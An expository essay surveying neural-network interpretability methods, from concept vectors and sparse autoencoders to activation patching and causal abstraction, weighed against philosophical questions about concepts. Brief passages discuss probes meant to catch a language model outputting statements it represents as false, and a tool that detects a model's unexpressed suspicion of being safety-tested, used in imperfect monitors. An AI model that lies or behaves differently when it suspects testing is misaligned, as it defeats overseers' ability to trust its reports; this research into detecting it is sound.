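Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in 2018. Unlike a probe, TCAV measures whether the network's answer is sensitive to the direction that examples of a concept pick out. The user chooses a layer and a class, and supplies examples of the concept and counterexamples, often random pictures. A linear classifier separates the activations of the two sets. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the examples.

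Let h be the layer's activations for some input x, and let g(h) be the score that the rest of the network then gives the class. The sensitivity of the class to the concept at x is the slope of the score in the direction v:

S(x) = [g(h + εv) − g(h)] / ε, as ε shrinks towards zero

The final output is the fraction of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive. A result near 1 suggests that a little more of the concept would strengthen the network's answer for almost every input in the class.

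Suppose the layer with units A and B belongs to a network whose score for "yes" is A − B. This is twice the number for colour, so the score doesn't depend on shape. The engineer asks whether "triangle" matters to the network's answer. With only the four original figures, her concept vector is (1, 0). A small step in this direction raises A and doesn't change B, so the score rises, and S(x) = 1 for every figure. According to the method, being a triangle favours "yes" in every case, which is false. With all eight figures, the concept vector has equal parts of A and B. A step in that direction raises both equally, so the score doesn't change, and S(x) = 0. The network is the same in both cases, so the false finding came entirely from her choice of examples.

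The same thing could easily happen with photographs. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, imagines a user who wants a concept vector for basketballs but whose collection contains no other orange objects. The vector might then stand for the colour orange. Random counterexamples give little protection, since few random pictures contain other orange objects. Freiesleben still counts the method's results as evidence that networks learn some human concepts. Its inventors found, for example, that one network used red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women. These findings are plausible, but pictures of women may also differ from the other pictures in clothing, setting or hair. The method also can't be used to search for concepts that people lack, because nobody could assemble the examples.

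### Do single units stand for concepts?

Network dissection starts from a unit and looks for a concept that matches it. It needs a collection of pictures in which people have outlined the regions that show, for instance, an airplane or grass. A unit of a convolutional network has an activation at each position in a picture. The researcher keeps only the positions where a given unit is most active and compares that region with the outlined one, using a measure called intersection over union:

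IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them)

The measure is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The output is the concept in the collection that best matches the unit, with its score.

Bau and colleagues, who developed the method, trained a network to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars and found that it had a unit for airplanes, although they had never given it the label "airplane". Räz takes such results as evidence that networks learn something about how concepts are related, since airplanes help to identify more than one kind of scene. But the method picks the best match from a fixed list of concepts, which may not include the right one. Räz compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's objection to inferring that the best available explanation is true, since it may be the best of a bad lot. Letting people look at the active regions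 instead avoids the fixed list, but what the unit detects remains ambiguous. Räz suggests that a unit that seems to detect airplanes may be detecting shiny tubes with horizontal bars.

Freiesleben reviewed the evidence that single units stand for human concepts and found it weak. For part of a network to represent a concept, he requires that it be active for instances of the concept and that removing or altering it change how the network handles the concept. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.04, which two regions of the same size reach if they share only 8% of their area. Even the best examples that they show have an IoU of at most 0.30. In ResNet, the network with the most such detectors, only a small fraction of the units pass the 0.04 threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Some concepts match many units,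 up to 37 for "airplane".

These figures aren't quite as bad as they look, because the measure is strict. Two regions of equal size that share 46% of their area score only 0.30. A unit that is active only on airplanes, and over just a tenth of each one, can't score above 0.1, even though its activity would be an excellent sign of an airplane. Bau and colleagues also found that the matches got worse when they mixed the units' activations, so the units match human concepts better than arbitrary directions do. Freiesleben has stronger grounds for doubt in his second requirement, because removing such units usually had a small effect on the network's accuracy for the relevant class.

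Freiesleben is equally sceptical of feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an artificial picture until a chosen unit is as active as possible. For one unit, three slightly different runs produced pictures in which people see cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things. Freiesleben asks how anyone can be sure that these odd pictures reveal anything about what the unit means. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, but don't store them in single units.

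Some researchers have since become more optimistic about interpreting units in language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which found that most units had a single role when their activity was sorted by context and by what it contributed. Automatically written descriptions also predicted when units would be active. testingthewaters objects that these results depend on the texts Goodfire used. A description that works on ordinary documents might fail on gibberish, attempts to trick the model, or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Descriptions of whole classifiers showed the same weakness on altered photographs.

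Räz proposes combining the methods to make them more reliable. If TCAV and feature visualisation both point to the same concept, we should have more confidence in the result, since feature visualisation relies on optimising an image and TCAV doesn't. This helps against errors peculiar to one method, but it helps less when the methods share examples. A probe and a concept activation vector trained on the same pictures of orange basketballs, for example, may agree because both detect the colour orange rather than basketballs.

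### Truth or common belief

The ambiguity matters most for probes meant to detect whether a language model represents a statement as true. A reliable probe could show when a model outputs a statement that it internally represents as false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small networks to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The statements covered topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. The probes did much better than chance on a topic excluded from their training data.

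But nearly every true statement in a collection of this kind is also widely believed, and most of the false ones are things people would write only by mistake. So "true", "commonly believed" and "likely to appear in print" apply to almost the same statements. Choosing new topics doesn't separate these properties, because common opinion about chemical elements is as accurate as common opinion about cities.

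Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided labels altogether. They gave the model each statement in two versions, one that affirms it and one that denies it, and looked for a probe whose answers were consistent. If p⁺ is the probability of truth that the probe assigns to the affirmation and p⁻ the probability it assigns to the denial, training minimises the average of

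[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one version is true. The second is small when the probe is confident, which stops it from outputting 0.5 every time.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods. They trained probes of Azaria and Mitchell's kind on ordinary statements, then tried them on statements with "not" inserted. A probe that had found truth should have stayed accurate, since a language model can process negation well, but accuracy dropped to roughly the level of guessing. They also gave a reason to doubt the method that uses no labels. Many properties other than truth, including common belief, are consistent in the required way. Suppose a probe assigns 1 to whatever most people believe and 0 to whatever most people reject. For "The Earth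 is round" and its denial, p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, so both terms are zero and the probe gets a perfect score, whether or not most people are right.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that a probe can have zero loss while sorting questions by any yes-or-no property, not just by common belief. In one experiment, they added an irrelevant word to the questions, "banana" to some and "shed" to others, and the probes often sorted the questions by that word instead of by the answer.

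The failure with "not" has much the same structure as the engineer's two-unit layer. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, found two directions in the activations of several language models. One follows truth in both affirmative and negated sentences, while the other follows truth in affirmative sentences and reverses in negated ones. The two always agree on affirmative sentences, just as shape and colour agree in the four figures, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences can learn any mixture of the two directions. This explains why the earlier probes failed. Training on both kinds of sentence is a good repair because it separates the directions.

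A classifier that seems to sort statements by truth may still be sorting them by common belief. To tell which, a researcher needs statements on which truth and common belief differ, such as popular misconceptions about history or diet. She can find some, but whoever labels them will label as true only what they or the experts they consult accept. In every training set she makes honestly, the statements labeled true will be the ones these experts accept. Only events that prove the experts wrong could separate truth from expert opinion, and then the labels would change to match the new expert opinion.

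More recent results suggest that familiarity also plays a part. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle*, reworded statements or added typing errors without changing the meaning. The less a statement resembled the models' training text, the less well probes could separate true from false. This would happen if the internal state tracked how familiar a claim looks, but it would also happen if the state tracked truth and the model processed garbled text poorly. The result therefore favours the familiarity interpretation only slightly.

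### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Probes answer questions that a researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, works from the activations alone. It takes a vector x of activations, usually from a language model, and turns it into a much longer vector a, in which most entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from a. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, describe the basic version roughly as follows:

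a = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Va + d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of a)

W and V are tables of weights that training adjusts, b and d are constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstructions, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Another version, called Top-K, keeps only the k largest entries. Each entry of a is a candidate feature, also called a neuron of the SAE. To find out what it means, a person or another language model looks at the inputs that activate it most and writes a description. This last step relies on examples again, and Zhang and colleagues point out that in practice a set of examples, not a direction, determines how people interpret such a neuron.

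If an SAE found the features that a model really uses, retraining it from different starting weights should produce the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that it often doesn't. When SAEs with about 131,000 features were trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, they shared only 30% of their features. Basic SAEs were more stable than Top-K SAEs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

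In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information that mattered for reconstructing the activations and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. They weren't pure noise, though, because groups of them covered the same small region of the vector space in each run, even though each run divided that region differently.

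The two-unit layer is a simple example. Someone could describe its activations by one direction for shape and another for colour, or by the sum and the difference of shape and colour. Both pairs span the same plane, so either can rebuild every activation exactly. If one run of an SAE found the first pair and another run the second, both would capture the same information, but only the first would include "triangle" as a feature. A sparsity penalty, which discourages using many entries, sometimes favours one pair. On the four original figures, the sum alone is enough to describe the activations, so the penalty would favour a feature that mixes triangle with red.

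Features can also look meaningful when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Automatically generated descriptions of the features scored about as well on automatic checks as those for trained models. Presumably the structure came from the text itself, since a random network still produces similar activations for similar words. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead made parts of the SAE random, and these versions did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. On artificial data, ordinary SAEs reconstructed most of the signal but recovered only a small share of the features the researchers had built in. A convincing description of a feature is therefore weak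 evidence that the model uses the concept described.

### Concepts as sets

To address the uncertainty about what a feature means, Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of inputs. A human concept is the set of examples that people put under it, and an SAE neuron's concept is the set of inputs that activate it. Testing whether an SAE has learned a concept then means comparing these sets. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three grades of match. A neuron, or a group of neurons that must all be active together, *detects* a concept if it covers every example of it, *separates* the concept if it also excludes everything else in the data, and *approximates* the concept if it does this nearly correctly even outside the range of the data.

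The definition allows exact results. In the basic version, each neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a single neuron can separate a concept only if some flat boundary has all the concept's examples on one side and everything else on the other. In the eight-figure case, no single neuron can pick out the figures that are red or triangular but not both. Two neurons can do it together if one is active when shape plus colour is less than 1 and the other is active when it is more than −1, because only blue triangles and red squares activate both. Each neuron alone responds to three of the four kinds of figure and would look muddled to anyone reading its top examples, but both are needed to separate the concept.

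Zhang and colleagues then examined 36 SAEs of the language model Gemma-2-2B on about 169,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes. They asked whether the SAEs had neurons for simple concepts such as "begins with b". For each letter, they took the most selective neuron that responded to at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The set of tokens the neuron responded to came close to matching the set beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases. The neuron for b also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", and in general such neurons favoured tokens with the letter in second place. They seem to have learned something like "has the letter near the start". A rule for b scored 0.93 (where 1 is perfect) on tokens the researchers had held back, but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary, so testing on the held-back tokens alone would have led someone to name the wrong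 concept with confidence.

A second finding comes from an experiment with artificial data in which no concept was a special case of another. A hierarchy appeared anyway, because the regions in which groups of neurons were active tended to spread outwards and take in neighbouring concepts. A researcher could have mistaken this for evidence that the system treats one concept as a kind of another.

The set-based definition lets researchers measure mismatches, which improves on reading a few examples and guessing. But it also rules out the distinction that concerned Fodor. If a concept is a set of inputs, then "three-angled figure" and "three-sided figure" are the same concept, and so are any two descriptions that fit the same inputs in the data. Zhang and colleagues say they adopt this view because interpretability methods already work that way. Their third grade, which goes beyond the data,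 could separate "cow" from "grass".

### Turning activations into sentences

The newest tools produce sentences, so nobody has to guess a description from examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector h and writes a description of it, z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of

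‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. Nothing in this quantity requires z to be true, or even readable. The copies produced nonsense at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training them on summaries of text that another model had written. A further penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting away from ordinary language. They measure success as the proportion of the variation in activations that the reconstruction accounts for. This was 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

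The descriptions contain many false claims. When the researchers checked them against the text the model had been reading, claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims that recurred across several neighbouring words were more often true. Removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but not reliably enough to check claims one by one. These results concern claims about the text, which anyone can look up, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that they don't establish how often the tool is right about what the model is thinking.

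The researchers came closest to testing that with a model's suspicion that it is taking a safety test. The verbaliser mentioned tests more often for transcripts of real tests than for ordinary use, and less often after the researchers had rewritten the tests to be more realistic. They conclude that the tool can detect this suspicion even when the model doesn't express it. But a state that tracked only how much the text resembles a test would have varied in the same way, since realistic rewriting reduces that resemblance. The researchers recognised a similar difficulty when they graded the descriptions, and counted "this is a safety evaluation context" as a sign of suspicion, but not a description of a question as being in the style of a well-known exam. The automatic grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, which shows that the distinction is clear in the descriptions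 but not that it is clear in the activations.

Researchers can also read out individual words that a layer's activations make more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool of this kind by grouping similar activations, discarding groups that gave poor results, and filtering out spurious words. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. However, deciding which words are spurious requires some independent idea of what the layer should contain.

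Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the sentence-writing tool to the public as a way of turning its model Claude's thoughts into text. The company's interpretability team is more guarded. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that can soon help with safety, including tools that inspect activations directly. Translating activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to base monitors on it, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful without settling questions of content, even if it sometimes raises false alarms.

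### Three corners or three sides

Sentences seem able to draw distinctions that sets of examples can't. "Three-angled" and "three-sided" have different meanings, so a tool that wrote one and not the other would at least give one description rather than both. Suppose the engineer trains such a tool on a language model that reads descriptions of figures, and the tool describes some activation as "a figure with three sides".

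The choice of words could have come from the verbaliser rather than the activation. The verbaliser learned to write from human text, in which "triangle" is far more common than "trilateral", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the style of the summaries in the first stage of training persisted to the end. Such a habit would produce the same word whichever concept the activation expressed. To show that the word depended on the activation, the engineer would have to find that the alternative gave a worse reconstruction. But paraphrasing the descriptions, or even translating them into French, reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. This suggests that the verbaliser's choice of words didn't carry a private code, but it also makes the method poorly suited to choosing between two descriptions of the same thing. An average over many descriptions could conceal the effect of a few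 words, so she might still test this pair separately.

She might even find a clear difference. A language model probably has different activations after reading "trilateral" than after reading "triangle", since different words tend to follow, and the reconstructor could use this difference because it is a copy of the model. This would show that the state distinguishes two words, but not that the model has two concepts, since people also distinguish "city" from "metropolis" and may have one concept for both. An image classifier has no words of its own, so even this evidence would be missing, and a description of its activations would rely on a link to language trained separately on labelled pictures.

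Her best option may be to replace "three sides" with "three corners" in the description, rebuild the activation from the edited version and put it back into the running model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with other words, and sometimes the model's behaviour changed accordingly. If her edit changed the model's output about the figure, the two descriptions would differ in effect as well as wording.

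## Evidence from changing internal states

A probe can detect a property that the network never uses. In the two-unit layer described earlier, the sum of the activations gives a figure's shape, but the network's score is their difference, which depends only on colour. A probe for "triangle" could be perfectly accurate on this layer without showing anything about how the network sorts.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give a purer example. They imagine an exact copy of a language model with one extra unit, whose activation is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the copy produces the same output as the original for every text, even though anyone who reads the unit can tell the subject's gender. Researchers therefore have to change a network's internal states to find out whether it uses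 the information they carry.

### Removal, steering and swapping

The simplest change is to remove something. An engineer can set a unit's activation to zero, or take one direction out of a layer and leave the rest alone. If h is the vector of activations and v is a direction of length 1, the vector without that direction is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

For a red triangle, the two-unit layer has activations (2, 0), and the network's score, the first activation minus the second, is 2. The layer encodes shape along (1, 1)/√2. Removing that direction leaves (1, −1), and the score is still 2. The layer encodes colour along (1, −1)/√2, and removing that direction instead leaves (1, 1), which gives a score of 0. So the network uses colour and ignores shape, although a probe could read both equally well.

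Removing part of a large network can mislead in either direction. Other parts sometimes compensate for the missing one, so removing a part that the network normally uses may have little effect. A large effect doesn't prove that the part performs the function being studied, because the function may only depend on it, as a radio's sound depends on a fuse that doesn't carry the audio signal.

Steering strengthens a state instead of removing it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When they held the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and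 Queloz conclude that the feature is a cause of the model's behavior and not just a correlate. Because its strongest responses are also only to the bridge, they think it does much of what a concept does in people.

The experiment shows that the state can make the model talk about the bridge. But ten times the maximum is far outside the model's normal range, and a state that can cause an output at that level isn't necessarily what causes it in ordinary use.

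Swapping avoids such extreme values. The engineer runs the network on one input, the source, and records a state. She then runs it on another input, the base, replaces the corresponding state with the recorded one, and lets the network finish. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls this an interchange intervention, and other researchers call it activation patching. The network itself produced the new value, but it may never have produced that value together with the other states of the base run.

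### Scoring a match with an algorithm

Researchers can use swaps to test a proposal about the whole procedure a network follows. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. One version has two shapes and two faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and otherwise "no". One algorithm for the puzzle checks whether the shapes match, then whether the faces match, and answers "yes" if the two results agree.

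Suppose the base has two identical diamonds and two different faces, so that the answer is "no". The source has two identical faces. If we take the result "the faces match" from the algorithm's run on the source and insert it into its run on the base, the answer becomes "yes". A network that follows this algorithm should have a state corresponding to that result, and swapping the state should change the network's answer to "yes" as well. Researchers try many such swaps and compute the interchange intervention accuracy:

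accuracy = (swaps after which network and algorithm agree) / (all swaps tried)

If the two always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the parts it does include.

The corresponding state can be hard to find. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this puzzle, no group of units matched the steps of the algorithm. They found a match only after rotating the axes of a layer so that each new axis mixed several units. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The resulting map is therefore trained, as a probe is, and the training favors maps that make the proposal succeed.

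Someone also has to propose the algorithm. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that a program can discover one unaided in systems where many small parts do similar jobs. But its test on a network that solves an arithmetic task was only qualitative, so people will probably have to propose most algorithms for now.

### Corners and sides

Three hypothetical classifiers detect triangles among closed figures with straight sides. Each counts a figure's corners and its sides. Classifier A answers "yes" if the number of corners is 3, B if the number of sides is 3, and C if the average of the two numbers is 3. A closed figure has as many corners as sides, so the three classifiers agree on every possible figure.

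An engineer shows each classifier a triangle and changes one of the counts before the classifier answers. She could take the new value from a run on a square.

| Change during a triangle run | A (corners) | B (sides) | C (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes | yes |
| corner count set to 4 | no | yes | no |
| side count set to 4 | yes | no | no |

C answers "no" both times because either change makes the average 3.5. The engineer has distinguished three mechanisms that no permitted input could distinguish, by producing a combination inside the classifier, four corners with three sides, that no closed figure could cause.

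However, swaps don't separate every pair of mechanisms. Suppose a classifier D answers "yes" only if both counts are 3. It gives the same answers as C in every row of the table. The two would differ if the corner count were 4 and the side count 2, because the average would be 3 and only C would answer "yes". But the engineer can't get a side count of 2 from another run, because no closed figure with straight sides has two sides. Counts taken from real figures are always at least 3, so their average is 3 only when both are 3. To tell C from D, she has to set a count by hand to a value the classifier never produces. In a trained network, that would raise the same doubt as steering a feature to ten times its maximum.

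### From a mechanism to a concept

The example assumed that the engineer knew which state was the corner count. Closed figures always have as many corners as sides, so she couldn't identify that state using a probe trained on such figures or the accuracy score. Suppose she proposes that classifier A counts sides and answers "yes" if there are three, and she matches "number of sides" with the state that is really A's corner count. When she swaps in that state from a square, A answers "no", as her algorithm predicts. Her algorithm also correctly predicts A's answer for every other swap between closed figures, so the false proposal scores 100%.

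She can correct the label by checking which earlier units the state depends on. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related general point that agreement under intervention does not by itself show where in the network each variable of the algorithm is.

Even if the engineer establishes that A counts corners, it doesn't follow that A sorts by the concept of a three-angled figure. A may use corners only as a sign of three sides, just as a nurse may use groans as a sign of pain. In the terms of Fodor's fourteenth footnote, the engineer has established the state's causal role but not what it represents.

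Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for a state to represent a property during a task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. A's corner count easily meets all three for the number of corners. But it also carries perfect information about the number of sides, and A would do just as well at a task described as finding three-sided figures. When the engineer sets the count to 4 during a triangle run, the state misrepresents the number of sides as much as the number of corners.

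The count could be about sides even if it carries information about them only by way of corners. A fuel gauge carries information about fuel only by way of the height of a float, and we still take it to be about fuel. Geiger and colleagues assume that a system's inputs and outputs already have contents and ask what the states in between represent, rather than trying to derive content from structure alone. So the content of A's count may depend on whether A's "yes" means "three-angled" or "three-sided", which we can't tell from the wiring.

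They also acknowledge that it is hard to explain how a network could misrepresent something, for a reason that resembles the disjunction problem. If a network treats one pair of different faces as a match, then strictly speaking it implements an algorithm that includes that exception, so it has made no mistake. To call the answer an error, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm without the exception, even though it fits the network slightly less well.

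### Two theories of one language

Philosophers of language faced a similar problem about grammar. People follow grammatical rules they can't state, and Chomsky explained this by crediting them with tacit knowledge of the rules. In 1970 Quine asked what could make one set of rules the one that guides a speaker if another set fits everything the speaker says equally well.

Gareth Evans answered with an artificial language in a 1981 essay. The language has 100 sentences, each joining one of ten names to one of ten predicates. One theory of the language gives the meaning of each sentence separately, in 100 rules. Another has 21 rules, one for each name, one for each predicate and one for combining them. The two theories give every sentence the same meaning, but Evans held that they imply different dispositions in a speaker.

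The difference appears when the speaker's abilities change. Suppose she knows all the predicates and hears a new name in two or three sentences. If she has the structure of the shorter theory, she should then understand the name in the other sentences too. If she has 100 separate abilities, she will have to learn each of those sentences. On the shorter theory, an injury that destroys her grasp of one name should also make her lose all ten sentences containing it, whereas on the longer one she could lose any sentence and keep the rest. As with classifiers A and B, we can't distinguish the two theories by ordinary cases, but we can by a change inside the system.

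Martin Davies developed this idea into a condition on mechanisms, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models. When several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, Davies asks whether one component, a "causal common factor", is involved in all of them. If so, changing that component should affect every case in the pattern. In a system that has memorised each case separately, changing one should not affect the others.

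Davies himself denied that neural networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge. He required inputs with a shared meaning to have some identical property that activates the common factor, and in such a network the pattern for "coffee" varies with the words around it. Budding thinks similarity is enough. Modern language models give related words nearby vectors, which can lead to the same processing but don't always, so her argument depends heavily on her evidence from interventions.

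In 2022, Meng and colleagues changed weights in a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone. If the model had stored a separate answer for each wording, only the edited wording should have been affected. Budding regards the result as preliminary evidence of a causal common factor, but notes that the edits were not perfectly general or specific. She also reports that Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well. This weakens the evidence considerably, because an edit might override the stored fact on its way to the output without changing the mechanism that normally supplies it.

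Networks may also move from one of Evans's theories to the other during training. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly begins to handle new ones correctly. When this happens, the network usually becomes simpler by standard measures, as one would expect if a few general rules had replaced many particular ones.

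None of this was supposed to show that a speaker has concepts of the rules. Budding points out that someone may tacitly know a rule of syntax without having the concepts needed to state it. She also cites Evans and Davies for the view that such states serve narrow purposes, like forming sentences, while a belief can be used for almost any purpose. So even if one mechanism handles all the triangles a classifier is given, the tradition that made such mechanisms important gives no reason to conclude that the classifier has the concept of a triangle.

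### Maps that fit any algorithm

The score for causal abstraction depends on the map between network and algorithm, and a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any algorithm fit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under certain assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that each input produces a different state in every layer, and that every possible output can result from some state of the layer. Under the first assumption, each layer retains all the information about the input, so an unrestricted map can compute the result of any step of the algorithm from that layer. After a swap, the map can also select a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. Researchers may therefore credit the network with computation that the map performs.

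Sutter and colleagues found that the problem also arises in practice. They used unfinished sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model has to complete with "Juana". Their proposed algorithm registers the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched language models with random weights on 100% of swaps, although an untrained model can't do the task. It also matched small trained models that had never learned the task, though less well.

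The maps did have low accuracy in one test, where none of the names in the sentences had been used to train them. A map that captured how a model tracks the order of names should work for any names, so the failure suggests these maps had memorised their training examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore think generalisation should matter a great deal, though they know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map may be.

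Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but draw a milder conclusion. They consider a circuit for the puzzle about shapes and faces. It computes whether the shapes match and, separately, computes the final answer from all four items at once, but no part of it compares just the faces. These two results together determine whether the faces match, so a suitable map can still identify a "faces match" variable in the circuit. Geiger and colleagues are willing to call this an implementation of the two-step algorithm, because the map gives real control over the circuit, but they deny that such an implementation is always a good explanation.

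In their view, a good explanation should help predict what a system will do in new circumstances. If a child solves the puzzle by comparing each pair, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also be able to solve a version with arrows in place of faces. If she can't, the state we called "sameness" covered at most sameness of faces. This reply works well for sameness, where there are many new cases to test, but less well for triangles, since every new closed figure that fits "three-angled" also fits "three-sided".

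### Features that appear only under intervention

Most researchers use only linear maps, which can stretch, rotate and mix directions but can't do elaborate calculations. *Parasite Features* shows that this restriction is only a partial safeguard. In its example of the extra unit for gender, suppose the model picks a plural verb when its activation along another direction is above zero, and singular subjects produce an activation of −0.5 along that direction. If we write the gender unit first, "the man" produces (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" produces (1, −0.5).

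Now suppose the search program returns the direction halfway between the two, (1, 1)/√2. Swapping that component from the run on "the woman" into the run on "the man" adds 1 to both numbers and gives (0, 0.5), so the model now predicts a plural verb. This happens because the swap reads gender from an idle unit and uses it to change a different part of the model. The result falsely suggests that the model has a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs.

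Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They searched for this absurd rule in an ordinary language model, Pythia-1b, and found a linear map that made it seem to hold. They also tested a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by representing whether to carry a one. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, while adding 18 and 11 doesn't, so if the hypothesis is right, swapping the "carry" state from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps made using a linear map produced such changes. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map relied on, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Another part of the model might have compensated, but the most natural reading is that the model hardly uses those dimensions.

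A researcher could make the same mistake with Classifier A. A search for its side count might return the direction halfway between the side count and the corner count. Copying the value along that direction from a square to a triangle would raise both counts from 3 to 4, and A would answer "no" because of the corner count. The researcher would then conclude that A relies on a feature for sides, although the side count doesn't affect its answer.

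In an earlier dispute over similar cases, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that some swaps create an illusion by activating pathways that are dormant in normal use. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't faulty merely because it uses directions that later layers ignore, and that the resulting explanations still allow prediction and control. This reply is fair for an engineer who wants to change what a model does, but less satisfactory for anyone asking what guides the model's sorting, because a swap can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

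A high score for swaps should count for much more when other tests support it. One test is to compare the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. *Parasite Features* reports that the two could line up in a genuine case, where the number of the subject determined the number of the verb, but were at right angles in the parasitic cases. Another test, when the network can already do the task, is to remove the feature.

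### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers can start with the network instead of an algorithm and look for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces some behaviour. They then work out what each part does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether either approach leads to a single explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

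This tiny network contained 85 different circuits that each did the task perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of simple logical steps. The researchers also started from algorithms instead of circuits. They tested only two and found 159 perfect ways of matching them to the network, with at least one for each algorithm. When they repeated the experiment with hidden layers of different sizes, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five.

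The count of circuits probably exaggerates the problem. Many of the 85 must overlap heavily, and some may differ only by a connection that has no effect. And a circuit's ability to do the task alone doesn't show that the full network uses it. The perfect matches for two different algorithms are more troubling, because they come from swaps in the running network. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer competing explanations.

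Larger networks can also have many circuits that adequately explain the same behavior. Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 adequate circuits in its last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines language models from three families, testing every subset of the small groups of neurons that a researcher would present as an explanation. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is mildly encouraging, but the tests covered only subsets of groups that someone had already selected.

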